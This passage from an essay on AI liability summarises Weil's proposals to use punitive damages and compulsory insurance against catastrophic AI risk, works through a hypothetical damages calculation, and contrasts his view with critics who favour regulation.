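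The size of the possible losses is a harder problem. A shaft could injure only the people near it, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm people in many countries on the same day. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A company can lose only what it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a loss a hundred times larger.

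Weil would therefore add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's actual loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer has been running such a risk. Suppose a model causes a $1 million break-in, and experts estimate that there will be one $1 trillion disaster for every 1,000 such break-ins. The developer could pay only $100 billion of the disaster's cost. The unpaid $900 billion, divided among the 1,000 break-ins, comes to $900 million each. A court could award up to that amount on top of the $1 million. Weil would add less if the precautions that prevent small break-ins would do little to prevent the disaster.

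The calculation depends on how many break-ins there would be for each disaster, which nobody knows. If the experts expected one disaster for every 100,000 break-ins, the extra sum would be $9 million instead of $900 million. American law also reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has never based them on harm that has not happened, so Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he summarises the plan, he agrees with a commenter that it would work poorly if disasters came without smaller accidents first. The plan might also lead developers to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger.

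His other proposal is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave there, lists it beside strict liability and punitive damages. A developer could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. The boiler insurers of the 1860s had no such power. But no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss, so the policy would protect people only if the insurer, fearing smaller claims, insisted on precautions that also prevented large ones.

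Critics of this approach would rely more on regulation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also does not require regulators to know the right precautions in advance, and nobody yet knows them for much of an AI model's behaviour.

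British factory law came to combine prosecution with damages. For the largest AI risks, the law has to rely more on regulation, because a regulator can stop a dangerous model before it causes a loss that its developer could never repay.
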